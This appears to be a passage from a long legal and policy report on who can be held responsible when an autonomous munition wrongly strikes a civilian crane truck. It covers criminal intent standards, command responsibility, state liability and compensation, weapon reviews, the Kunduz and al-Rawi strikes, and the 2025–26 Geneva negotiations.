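The definition also fits the facts badly, because the munition attacked whatever scored 0.94 or more rather than aiming at civilians. That is closer to an indiscriminate attack, one that fails to distinguish military from civilian targets. Bo notes that neither treaty defines a separate war crime that covers every such failure. International judges have partly filled this gap by treating some indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, as the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did in *Blaškić* and *Galić* and the ICC did in *Ntaganda*. Bo thinks this stretches the definition of the crime, since failing to aim properly is different from aiming at civilians.

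A prosecutor must also show that the attack was the defendant's own act. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines theories that treat a strike by an intelligent weapon as the weapon's own act. In the crane truck case, attributing the attack to the commander seems manageable. The munition operated according to its settings, and if the attack began at activation, as the ICRC believes, the commander carried it out by activating the weapon. The commander's state of mind is much harder to prove.

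### Intent and knowledge

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires both intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Someone who blows up an aircraft to destroy its cargo intends the passengers' deaths in this second sense, even without wanting them to die.

ICC judges have disagreed about how sure the person must be. In *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, Greipl (2023) traces the change. In 2007, pre-trial judges in the case against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga held that being aware of a risk and accepting it was enough, which lawyers call *dolus eventualis*. Two years later, other judges in the case against Jean-Pierre Bemba rejected this and required "virtual certainty". The appeals judges in Lubanga's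 case adopted the stricter test in 2014, and it remains the court's leading view.

Older law sets a lower standard. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for the crime in Additional Protocol I. A person is reckless if they know of a substantial risk and take it without justification. The table applies both standards to a commander in the crane truck case, assuming the court accepts the strike as an attack on civilians.

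| The commander's state of mind | Virtual certainty required | Recklessness enough |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted the munition to kill civilians | Guilty | Guilty |
| Was virtually certain that it would hit civilians | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| Knew that about half of its strikes in this area would be wrong | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty |
| Thought a threshold of 0.94 meant a 6% risk | Not guilty | Doubtful |
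| Never thought about mistakes | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The third row shows how strict the ICC's test is, because a commander who expects half of the strikes to hit the wrong vehicle is still far from certain that the next one will.

Scholars disagree about the first row. Most think that someone who wants to kill civilians is guilty even if success seemed unlikely, but Greipl reports a minority view that Article 30 also requires awareness that the deaths will follow. On that view, a commander who wanted to kill civilians could use the weapon's unpredictability as a defence.

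### Should knowingly taking a risk be enough?

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Bo considers semi-autonomous weapons and decision-support systems, whose users are more likely to go ahead with an attack despite the danger to civilians than to plan to kill them. Bo therefore argues that the war crime of attacking civilians should be broadened to cover recklessness and *dolus eventualis*, so that courts can convict someone who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians in an attack that relies on AI.

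Bo also finds that this change would often not lead to a conviction. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC statute* (2021), a summary of the article, explains that relying on software changes what people can know. Both recklessness and *dolus eventualis* require the defendant to have actually been aware of the risk. An officer who reads a score of 0.96 as near-proof that the vehicle is a launcher may never consider that it could be a crane truck.

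The difficulty is at least as great when no officer sees the target. A commander who has studied the test results and knows how rare launchers are in the area is easier to convict than one who never asked about either. Broadening the crime would therefore give officers a reason not to ask, unless the law also punished deliberate ignorance or failure to find out.

### From one strike to a hundred

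A force that uses the munition repeatedly can be much surer that mistakes will happen. If each strike independently has a 6% chance of hitting civilians, the chance that at least one of n strikes hits civilians is 1 − 0.94ⁿ.

| Strikes | Chance of at least one wrongful strike | Average number of wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.06 |
| 12 | 52% | 0.72 |
| 50 | 95% | 3 |
| 100 | 99.8% | 6 |

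Someone who orders 100 strikes can be virtually certain that the munition will kill civilians, without knowing when or where. That certainty depends partly on the strikes being independent. If mistakes cluster, perhaps because one town has many crane trucks, the average is still six mistakes, but the chance of a campaign with none is higher than the 0.2% for independent strikes.

A prosecutor could argue that the law does not require a killer to know who will die. Someone who hides six poisoned bottles among a hundred in a shop is virtually certain to poison a customer if the shop sells them all, even though any one bottle has only a 6% chance of being poisoned. By the same reasoning, a commander who launches 100 munitions on a single order knows that the order will kill civilians.

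The defence would answer that the crime concerns an attack, and that each strike was a separate attack with a 94% chance of hitting a launcher. It could also use Heller's cruise missile example. Even a reliable missile will probably malfunction at some point in a long war and kill civilians, but the soldier who fires it commits no crime unless he suspected it might malfunction. If knowing the overall error rate were enough for guilt, almost every senior commander in a long war would be a criminal. The poisoner also has no lawful purpose, whereas on average 94 of the 100 strikes destroy launchers.

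The defence seems to have the better argument if each strike was justified on its own and the commander ordered the strikes one at a time. Adding up acceptable risks does not make any of them criminal. The prosecution's case is stronger against a single order for 100 strikes, because that one decision is almost certain to cause civilian losses. But the prosecution would still have to show that the order was an attack on civilians, and not a lawful attack on launchers with foreseen civilian losses.

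The commander's position also changes as results come in. Suppose five of the first ten strikes hit vehicles that are not launchers. If the true error rate were 6%, five or more errors would occur in only about one in 6,600 sets of ten, so the commander could hardly keep believing that figure. Five errors in ten would be an ordinary result in the crane truck's search area, where about half the matches are wrong.

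A commander who continues the strikes then knows that each one has about an even chance of being a mistake. The chance of at least one more mistake in the next five strikes is about 97%. Under a recklessness standard, knowingly taking that risk would be strong evidence of guilt if the vehicles were civilian. Under the ICC's standard, much would depend on whether the judges considered the five strikes together or one by one.

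### Failing to stop the munition

The operator who activated the munition knew no more than the commander, and probably less. An operator faces more legal risk if they watch the weapon go wrong and do nothing. Suppose the munition sends back video and has already destroyed a civilian lorry. The operator then sees it turn towards the crane truck, has 15 seconds to call off the attack and lets it continue.

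The first obstacle to a conviction is that Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute both describe these crimes as acts, such as "launching" or "directing" an attack. Bo explains that most national legal systems can also convict someone who had a duty to prevent a harm and failed to, a doctrine called commission by omission. Additional Protocol I requires states to punish serious breaches that result from such failures. The Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions, and its drafters deleted a proposed one, so scholars disagree about whether the ICC could convict someone for failing to act.

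The doctrine also appears to apply only to crimes that require a result. The crime in Additional Protocol I requires death or serious injury, but the crime in the Rome Statute is directing the attack, whether or not anyone dies. The same operator might therefore be guilty before a national court that applies the Protocol but not guilty at the ICC.

Bo finds the necessary duty in the rules on precautions, which require an attacker to suspend an attack that is about to hit civilians. The operator must also have been able to stop the strike, which would have been impossible if jamming had cut the link or the dive had lasted only two seconds. For this reason, Bo treats the ability to supervise and halt a weapon as a precondition for accountability. According to the Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* (2023), Bo therefore recommends a new treaty obligation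 to keep autonomous weapons under human control.

In the original crane truck case, no officer saw the truck, so nobody had a chance to stop the strike. Unless a treaty requires a video link, a force can leave it out and so protect its operators from being charged with failing to stop a strike.

### Programmers and testers

A programmer who deliberately built the munition to attack civilians would be easy to convict, at least in principle. It would be harder to convict one who trained it on pictures that showed crane trucks only from the side.

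In *Are programmers in or 'out of' control?*, Bo (2022) prefers to ask whether the programmer could have foreseen the danger and whether preventing it was part of the programmer's job. Asking only whether the strike would have happened without the programmer's work is too broad, because the factory that made the camera would also qualify. Trouble with unfamiliar viewing angles would probably meet Bo's test. An outside company's mistake in labelling the pictures, or a new enemy trick that fed the sensors false data, might not.

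The programmer's conduct must also be linked to an armed conflict, but the programmer may have finished the work before the war began. Bo replies that programmers could conceivably write or update the software during the war, and that choices they made before it still control how the weapon behaves.

The mental element is again the main obstacle. There is no war crime of negligently attacking civilians, so a programmer who should have noticed the missing pictures but didn't is not a war criminal. In many countries, though, a programmer whose carelessness causes a fatal car crash may be charged with negligent homicide under civilian law. In practice, prosecutors may still choose to charge the person nearest the machine. After a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver and dropped their investigation of the company, although safety investigators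 found failings by both.

Bo thinks the most likely charge against a programmer would be creating a weapon that cannot distinguish civilian from military targets in any setting. The fault here lay in using the munition where launchers were rare. It would identify targets correctly far more often where they are common, so it does not fit that description.

A tester may know more than anyone else about the weapon's mistakes. Heller imagines an autonomous weapon that confuses police uniforms with military ones. The officer who activates it doesn't know about the problem, but the programmer who tested its object recognition does. Heller would convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime, so there would be no accountability gap. He argues that involving many people can make accountability easier, because only one of them needs to have known.

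A tester who saw the classifier mistake crane trucks for launchers and kept quiet probably could not be convicted of aiding a crime. Aiding normally requires someone else to have committed a crime, and the commander in Heller's example is innocent. The Rome Statute also requires the helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and a tester worried about missing a delivery date does not. If the tester knew about the crane trucks and the commander knew there was a building site in the area, neither knew enough to expect the strike, and criminal courts do not convict one person based on what another knew.

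Testers who report the problem are much less exposed to prosecution, and their report becomes evidence against any official who read it and fielded the weapon unchanged. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Bo quotes Gaeta's suggestion that if this duty also binds the legal reviewers who carry out the check, a serious failure could make them criminally responsible.

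### Command responsibility

Command responsibility appears to avoid the difficulty of proving intent. It makes superiors criminally liable if they failed to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. At the ICC, a military commander can be liable for crimes they "should have known" about, a standard close to negligence. If the munition counted as a subordinate, a prosecutor might need to prove only that its commander should have expected it to attack civilians.

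Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, explains why the doctrine of command responsibility doesn't extend to autonomous weapons. The doctrine depends on control over people, which ICC judges assess by looking at such things as a commander's power to discipline, promote and remove troops. The commander could limit where the munition flew or withdraw it from service, but that is true of any weapon. A commander can't punish a munition or send it for trial, and so could never fulfil the duty to punish.

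The subordinate must also have committed a complete crime, including its mental element. A munition has no intentions, so if the human operator had no criminal intent either, there is no crime for which the commander could be liable, and the easier "should have known" standard never applies.

The legal scholars Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, whom Spadaro discusses, compare the weapon to a subordinate who acts unlawfully but has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. On one view of the law, that subordinate's superior can still be guilty of failing to prevent the act. Spadaro answers that an excuse is an exception that depends on the person's circumstances, whereas a machine can never have a guilty mind. Extending this liability to autonomous weapons would also mean punishing commanders for events they could not foresee, which would violate the principle that there is no punishment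 without fault.

Command responsibility still applies between a commander and a human operator. The first time the munition destroys a civilian truck, perhaps nobody has committed a crime, but the commander and the operator then know that it can happen. If the operator keeps launching the munition and a later strike amounts to a war crime by the operator, the commander can be liable for not preventing it. Spadaro thinks a commander might have to withdraw the weapon until the fault is fixed. Commanders should also make sure in advance that operators understand how the weapon can fail and how to switch it off.

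Heller adds that prosecutors do not need to identify the subordinate responsible. In the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that it was enough to show that the culprits belonged to a group under the superior's control. Managers at a weapons company could similarly answer for their programmers, but the test for civilian superiors is stricter. Prosecutors must show that the managers knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

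### Don't soldiers' honest mistakes go unpunished too?

Heller accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes kill civilians without anyone being criminally responsible, but he replies to critics that the same is already true of human soldiers. A soldier who attacks an ambulance in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, even if the belief was grossly careless, because the soldier did not intend to attack anything protected. It is also not a war crime if an unexpected wind carries bombs aimed at a military base into a nearby neighbourhood.

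If a Reaper crew had watched the crane truck and honestly mistaken it for a launcher, the ICC could not have convicted them either. Heller concludes that the gap is an argument against autonomous weapons only if they make unpunishable mistakes more often than soldiers do. He expects them to make fewer in time.

Bo agrees that the gap already exists but objects to treating it as inevitable, because she thinks people could change its causes. In her view, the law mainly addresses intended harm, governments lack the will to pursue unintended harm, and many people assume that some mistakes are unavoidable in war. The word "mistake" can also hide failures throughout the targeting process. AI adds more people and steps to that process, so Bo wants courts to pay more attention to foreseeable risks and failures of supervision.

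Bo wrote in 2025 that no one had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or any other AI-enabled targeting system. This is weak evidence about whether the law could cover such a case, because there are few confirmed uses of autonomous weapons against people, and prosecutions for any unlawful attack in combat are rare.

Heller is right that the munition did not create the gap, but his comparison overlooks that nobody had any belief about the crane truck. When a soldier claims to have mistaken an ambulance for a tank, a court can test that belief, for example by asking whether the red cross was visible. In another respect, autonomous weapons may make guilt easier to prove. Every copy of the munition has the same weakness, so one mistake is a warning to everyone who uses it, while one soldier's error is little evidence of what the next soldier will do.

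### Kunduz and lesser offences

Military law can punish carelessness that falls short of a war crime. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which governs American forces, dereliction of duty includes failing to perform a duty through neglect. The prosecutor has to show that the accused had a duty and knew or reasonably should have known about it, but doesn't have to show that they meant to harm anyone. A commander can also impose administrative penalties without a trial.

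The American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015 shows how a force may use these powers. Drake's *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes a long series of errors. An AC-130 gunship took off early to attack a Taliban compound, without a list of protected buildings. Its video link failed, and enemy fire pushed it off course. The coordinates it had received then led to an empty field, so the crew looked for a building that resembled the compound. The one they found was a trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières.

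The crew sent the new coordinates to headquarters, where staff confirmed them without checking their own list of protected buildings, although the rules required them to. Troops on the ground also confirmed the target, although they could not see it. The gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m. and continued for 29 minutes. Staff at the American air base at Bagram learned at 2:20 that the building was a hospital, but nobody stopped the attack. The attack killed 42 people and injured 37.

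Drake classes the AC-130 as semi-autonomous, but people chose the building. The military's investigation found that the attack was unintentional and therefore not a war crime. Sixteen people received administrative punishments, and none faced criminal charges. That was very little for 42 deaths, though nobody was disciplined at all for the Kabul strike of 2021. A recklessness standard might have supported charges against people who confirmed a target they had not checked, or who could have stopped the attack after 2:20, depending on what each knew.

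Lesser offences are probably the most realistic basis for punishing someone over the crane truck. Spadaro quotes the 2012 edition of the American directive on autonomous weapons, which requires people who authorise or operate such weapons to do so "with appropriate care". A commander who never read the test results, or an official who approved the weapon without asking which civilian vehicles it had been tested on, may have neglected that duty.

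But "appropriate care" is vague, and a commander could say that the weapon had passed its tests and that nobody had mentioned crane trucks. At Kunduz, investigators could point to a specific list that staff had a duty to check. A similar case against the commander would be much easier to make if standing orders had required a check for building sites before launch, or set a maximum acceptable share of wrong matches for the area.

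## What does the state owe when no individual is to blame?

The state that launched the munition may be liable for the deaths in the crane truck even if no court could convict anyone involved. Under the international law of state responsibility, a state is liable for breaches by its armed forces whether or not any individual is found guilty.

### Whose act was the strike?

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed the main rules on state responsibility in 2001, and lawyers widely treat them as customary law. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, explains that a state is responsible if conduct is legally attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. In principle, the knowledge and intentions of the people involved are irrelevant unless the obligation itself refers to them.

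Attribution is simple in the crane truck case because a commander is an organ of the state. The state therefore answers for the commander's decision to use the munition, even if that decision went against orders. Some scholars have argued that a state could not answer for a fully autonomous machine unless the state directly and effectively controls what it does. Pacholska replies that the relevant conduct is the commander's, not the machine's.

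State responsibility also avoids one obstacle to prosecution, which is that a criminal court would not combine what a tester knew about crane trucks with what the commander knew about a building site. If both worked for the same state, a claimant could argue that the state had all the information it needed to foresee the mistake. The argument would be weaker if the tester worked for a private manufacturer that never passed on the results.

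### Does an honest mistake break the law?

It is harder to say whether the strike breached an obligation. Pacholska imagines a military base defended by an automatic gun that detects approaching people. One night, villagers fleeing an attack walk towards the base carrying machetes for protection and ignore its warnings. In one version, the commander asks sentries to look, and approves the attack after they also judge the group hostile. In the other, the gun fires without anyone checking.

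Pacholska thinks the commander who consulted the sentries may have broken no rule. If no other precaution was feasible, the attack was an honest and reasonable mistake, and it makes no legal difference whether the error began with the software or the sentries. The state is liable when the gun fires unchecked, because a further check was possible.

Other scholars hold that an attack on civilians always violates the rule of distinction, however reasonable the mistake. They point out that Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", but omits that word from the basic rule against attacking them, which suggests that the drafters would have required intent there if they had wanted to.

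Pacholska finds modest support for the opposite reading, that "directing" an attack at civilians implies some intent. Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken this view. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but found no evidence that Eritrea had meant to target civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 the High Court in London, ruling on arms exports to Saudi Arabia, described distinction as a ban on intentional attacks.

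These authorities are weak. Shelling often damages homes near a lawful target, so the commission's finding doesn't settle cases where the attacker targets the civilian object itself. Pacholska concedes that the High Court's remark may not have been necessary to its decision.

The disagreement may not matter in the case of the crane truck. About half the munition's matches in the search area would be wrong. If the commander could have sent a Reaper, or drawn the search area around a suspected launcher site, the attacker did not do everything feasible to verify the target, and the state is liable on either reading. If instead 999 in 1,000 matches were correct, no better check was available, and the munition still hit the truck, the state would be liable only if distinction forbids honest mistakes.

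Pacholska notes that a simple mechanical malfunction usually counts as force majeure, an event beyond a state's control that excuses it, whereas an overlooked design failure could make the state liable for reviewing the weapon badly. The crane truck case is closer to a design failure, because no part of the munition was broken and its classifier did what its training had prepared it to do.

Pacholska also proposes that the law treat future weapons that could rewrite their own instructions as agents of the state. The state would then answer for them directly, and nobody would have to blame a commander who had used a properly tested weapon. This would attribute the strike to the state, but it might not settle whether the strike was unlawful. If violating the principle of distinction requires intent, a machine without intentions could not violate it.

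### War torts

Additional Protocol I makes a state that violates it liable to pay compensation "if the case demands". In practice the claim usually belongs to the victims' own state, which may be too weak to press it or may not want to. If the strike was lawful, the attacking state generally owes the victims' families nothing.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a remedy modelled on accident law. In *War Torts* (2016), which Pacholska cites, she argued that autonomous weapons could do things that look like war crimes, such as destroying a village, without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She proposed that states should have to pay for "war torts", serious violations of the law of war, even without proof that any person was at fault. Criminal law would still deal with wilful wrongdoing. In a 2022 article she extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including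 harm from lawful attacks.

The extension would make a large difference to the families of the two people in the truck. Under the 2016 proposal, they would still have to show a serious violation, which reopens the argument about honest mistakes. Under the later proposal, they would only have to show that the state's munition caused the deaths.

Making states pay compensation could also prevent some mistakes. Suppose better training pictures would cost $4 million and prevent five wrongful strikes. If the state owed $1 million for each wrongful strike, buying the pictures would save it $5 million in compensation, more than they cost. If it owed only $12,000 for each, the pictures would save it $60,000, and it would have no financial reason to buy them.

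One objection is that a rich state might treat compensation for civilian deaths as a running cost, or pay families promptly to avoid an inquiry. Crootof's scheme leaves criminal liability in place, but it cannot make prosecutors bring charges. If states owed compensation only for harm from autonomous weapons, a force could also avoid paying by shelling the area with artillery, which might kill more people. Covering every weapon would remove that incentive, but it would make the scheme far more expensive, and the states that fight most would have to agree to it.

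Governments already make some payments, usually *ex gratia*, meaning as a favour and without admitting legal responsibility. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS *Vincennes* shot down their airliner, at $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. After the attack on the Kunduz hospital, the United States paid about $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury. At the Kunduz rate, the two deaths in the crane truck would cost the state about $12,000.

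Some scholars infer from such payments that states do not regard honest mistakes as violations. Pacholska considers this inference weak, because states compensate the victims of obvious violations in the same way.

### Review and approval before a weapon is used

Several of the state's duties arise long before a strike. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers might find the munition lawful to use over a desert where nearly every large vehicle is a launcher, but unlawful over a district with building sites. A useful review would therefore state where commanders may use the weapon, as well as whether the state may buy it.

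The United States has not joined the Protocol, but a Department of Defense directive requires legal reviews. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They need approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition approves in place of the under secretary for research and engineering.

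During development, these officials must check that the design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets". Before fielding, they must confirm that testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. There must also be a system for detecting changes in the surroundings or the data that could cause failures.

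Officials who took these requirements seriously might have asked whether anyone had tested the munition on crane trucks. But the directive sets no maximum error rate. It assigns an under secretary to oversee the development of minimum standards of risk and reliability, and its stated aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission. Its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is deliberately vague. Just Security cites a 2016 American statement that the right level depends on the weapon's operating environment.

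A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that they fall outside what the officials approved. Moving the munition from a desert to the edge of a town might qualify, but someone has to notice the change and decide that it is substantial.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the whole process in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, calls this a significant loophole. It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. That statement is old, and the directive exempts several categories of weapon, including guns that defend ships against missiles. But it means that in the policy's first seven years, the review was not known to have stopped or changed any weapon.

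### What an inquiry would need to know

Customary law requires a state to investigate war crimes that its forces may have committed in a strike. An honest mistake is not a war crime, but nobody can tell whether a mistake was honest without investigating it.

The American directive calls for technology and data sources that relevant staff can audit, but it doesn't list what a unit must keep after a strike. The duties to verify targets, review weapons, test them and stop an attack that is going wrong each require some evidence. Together, these duties suggest the following record for the crane truck.

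| Record | What investigators could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Software version | Whether the software in the munition was the software that officials had tested and approved |
| Test results for this environment | How often the classifier mistook civilian vehicles for launchers in similar surroundings, and who had seen the results |
| Threshold, and who approved it | Who accepted the balance between wrongful strikes and missed launchers, and their reasons for choosing 0.94 |
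| Area and time limits | Whether the munition stayed within them, and what the commander knew about civilian sites inside |
| Sensor data | Whether the crane or the people in the cab were visible |
| Score and label | How the munition came to treat a score of 0.96 as permission to strike, and how the truck had scored on earlier looks |
| Any chance to abort | Whether the data link worked, what an operator could see and how many seconds they had |

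The software version is easy to overlook. Investigators who had it could run the truck's picture through the same classifier, then paint out the crane's arm and see whether the score fell below 0.94. They cannot rerun a human decision this way. If they used a later version on the original picture, they might get a score of 0.91 and wrongly conclude that the munition had attacked despite a score below its threshold. The White House memorandum of June 2026 would help American forces keep track of versions, because it directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

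A munition destroys its memory when it explodes, so it would have to transmit the picture and score beforehand. A compressed 50-kilobyte picture takes four seconds to send over a 100-kilobit-per-second link. Jamming could prevent the transmission, but it would not explain the loss of the test results, the threshold or the mission limits, which the force had before launch.

Keeping the scores of vehicles that the munition did not strike would also help. If dozens of ordinary lorries had scored between 0.90 and 0.94 in the first ten minutes, that would suggest the classifier was performing poorly in this area, and an operator receiving those scores might have ended the mission.

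### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

Investigators may not be able to establish even whether software was involved. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, worked with The Independent to investigate whether AI had helped select the target, in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

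There was good reason to think so, because later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, had told Bloomberg that computer vision helped identify targets for the strikes. The algorithms came from Project Maven, a decision-support system, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon.

When Airwars asked about al-Rawi's death, a military spokesperson said a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication" that AI was used at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described.

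Both statements could be true, because an investigation will find no sign of AI if nobody recorded its use. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the American military's assessments of whether strikes harmed civilians. So far, these assessments have not explored the technology used to choose the target.

The case is not evidence that software made a mistake. Al-Rawi was standing near the car, so the attackers could have failed to see him even if Maven identified the car correctly or played no part. But without a record, nobody can tell which explanation is right, and Central Command cannot learn from the strike whether its software needs correcting.

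The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty from the night's strikes. A letter dated 29 January 2025 offered al-Rawi's brother condolences but did not mention the circumstances or any steps towards accountability. The brother says the family received no payment from the American military, and the spokesperson declined to comment on that. Under a compensation scheme limited to autonomous weapons, a family in this position would first have to prove that a machine had selected the target, using records the state may not have.

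Tracking AI's role seems feasible. According to Airwars, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now uses AI so routinely that it has a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. If that notice stayed with a target's file until the strike, an investigator could at least answer the question that Central Command could not.

### The Geneva drafts

In the Geneva talks on new rules, the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, repeatedly revised his working draft. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists versions from 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, then draft reports from July and 3 September.

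The December version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, included a section on responsibility. States, parties to a conflict and individuals would remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Their responsibility would last throughout a weapon's life, so it would cover the developers and testers of the crane truck munition as well as its commander. States would also have to ensure individual accountability, partly by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control.

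Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), a campaign coalition's response to that section, welcomed the principle but argued that responsibility means little unless people have meaningful control over the weapon. That criticism is fair, because a rule that responsibility stays with people doesn't identify which person is responsible, and in the crane truck case several people could each blame another.

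The July draft was more specific about control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group's September session, lists the draft's main requirements. A responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon so that a person could assess whether its use was lawful. Users would limit the type of target, the area, the time and the number of attacks. Only a human could change the weapon's targets or mission settings, and people would have to be able to deactivate it. The last two requirements would rule out a munition that lowered its own threshold in flight, or one that nobody could recall.

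The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) supported the July draft as a basis for negotiating a treaty but proposed two additions. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk of hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The second would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks. A bus carrying troops is a military objective only because of its use, and it may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon finds it. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but the July draft did not.

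Neither addition would have saved the people in the crane truck, because the munition's target profile described a vehicle and launchers are military objectives by nature. Two other provisions that the ICRC wanted to keep would have come closer to protecting them. One would prohibit using a weapon where people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires, and the other would require testing in realistic and varied surroundings.

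### What governments agreed

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports a Dutch announcement that 128 states had agreed. Consensus required a weaker text. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records Austria complaining that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control.

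France named four matters the report left for later: legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon changing its own mission settings, the technical details of testing, and how to put accountability into practice. An inquiry into the crane truck would need answers on most of these. The report affirms the need for human control and judgment, but according to Italy's delegate, people may exercise them "directly or indirectly". That wording seems to leave room for a commander who controls a munition only through the settings chosen before launch.

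The agreed elements are not law. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it could join the consensus only on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations.

States that want a binding treaty argue that existing law is too open to interpretation. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches" that could undermine that law, and said humans must always remain in control. South Africa thought more than a decade of discussion justified moving to negotiations. Switzerland wanted a legally binding instrument, but would accept one that combined binding rules with political commitments.

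Russia replied that existing law applies fully to these weapons and that it had seen no convincing argument for further restrictions. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war, and wants each state to choose its own form of human control. India was concerned that new rules could hold back legitimate research or stigmatise the technology, and pointed out that states face different threats. The United States asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply and when a state must review a modified weapon. It also suggested that governments share information about their practice.

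The law of war covers autonomous weapons, as Russia says, but it does not give one answer in the case of the crane truck, because states disagree about how much doubt an attacker may accept and lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake is a violation. A treaty would help only if it settled such questions. General wording about "control" and "judgment" would leave each government to decide whether a threshold of 0.94 was enough.

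According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, the expert group recommended that the convention's review conference in November 2026 endorse the agreed elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the group would continue its work. Austria warned that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve the remaining issues. The United States thought the group would almost certainly need several more years, with more sessions in each. Because the decision required consensus, any state opposed to binding rules could block a mandate to negotiate them.
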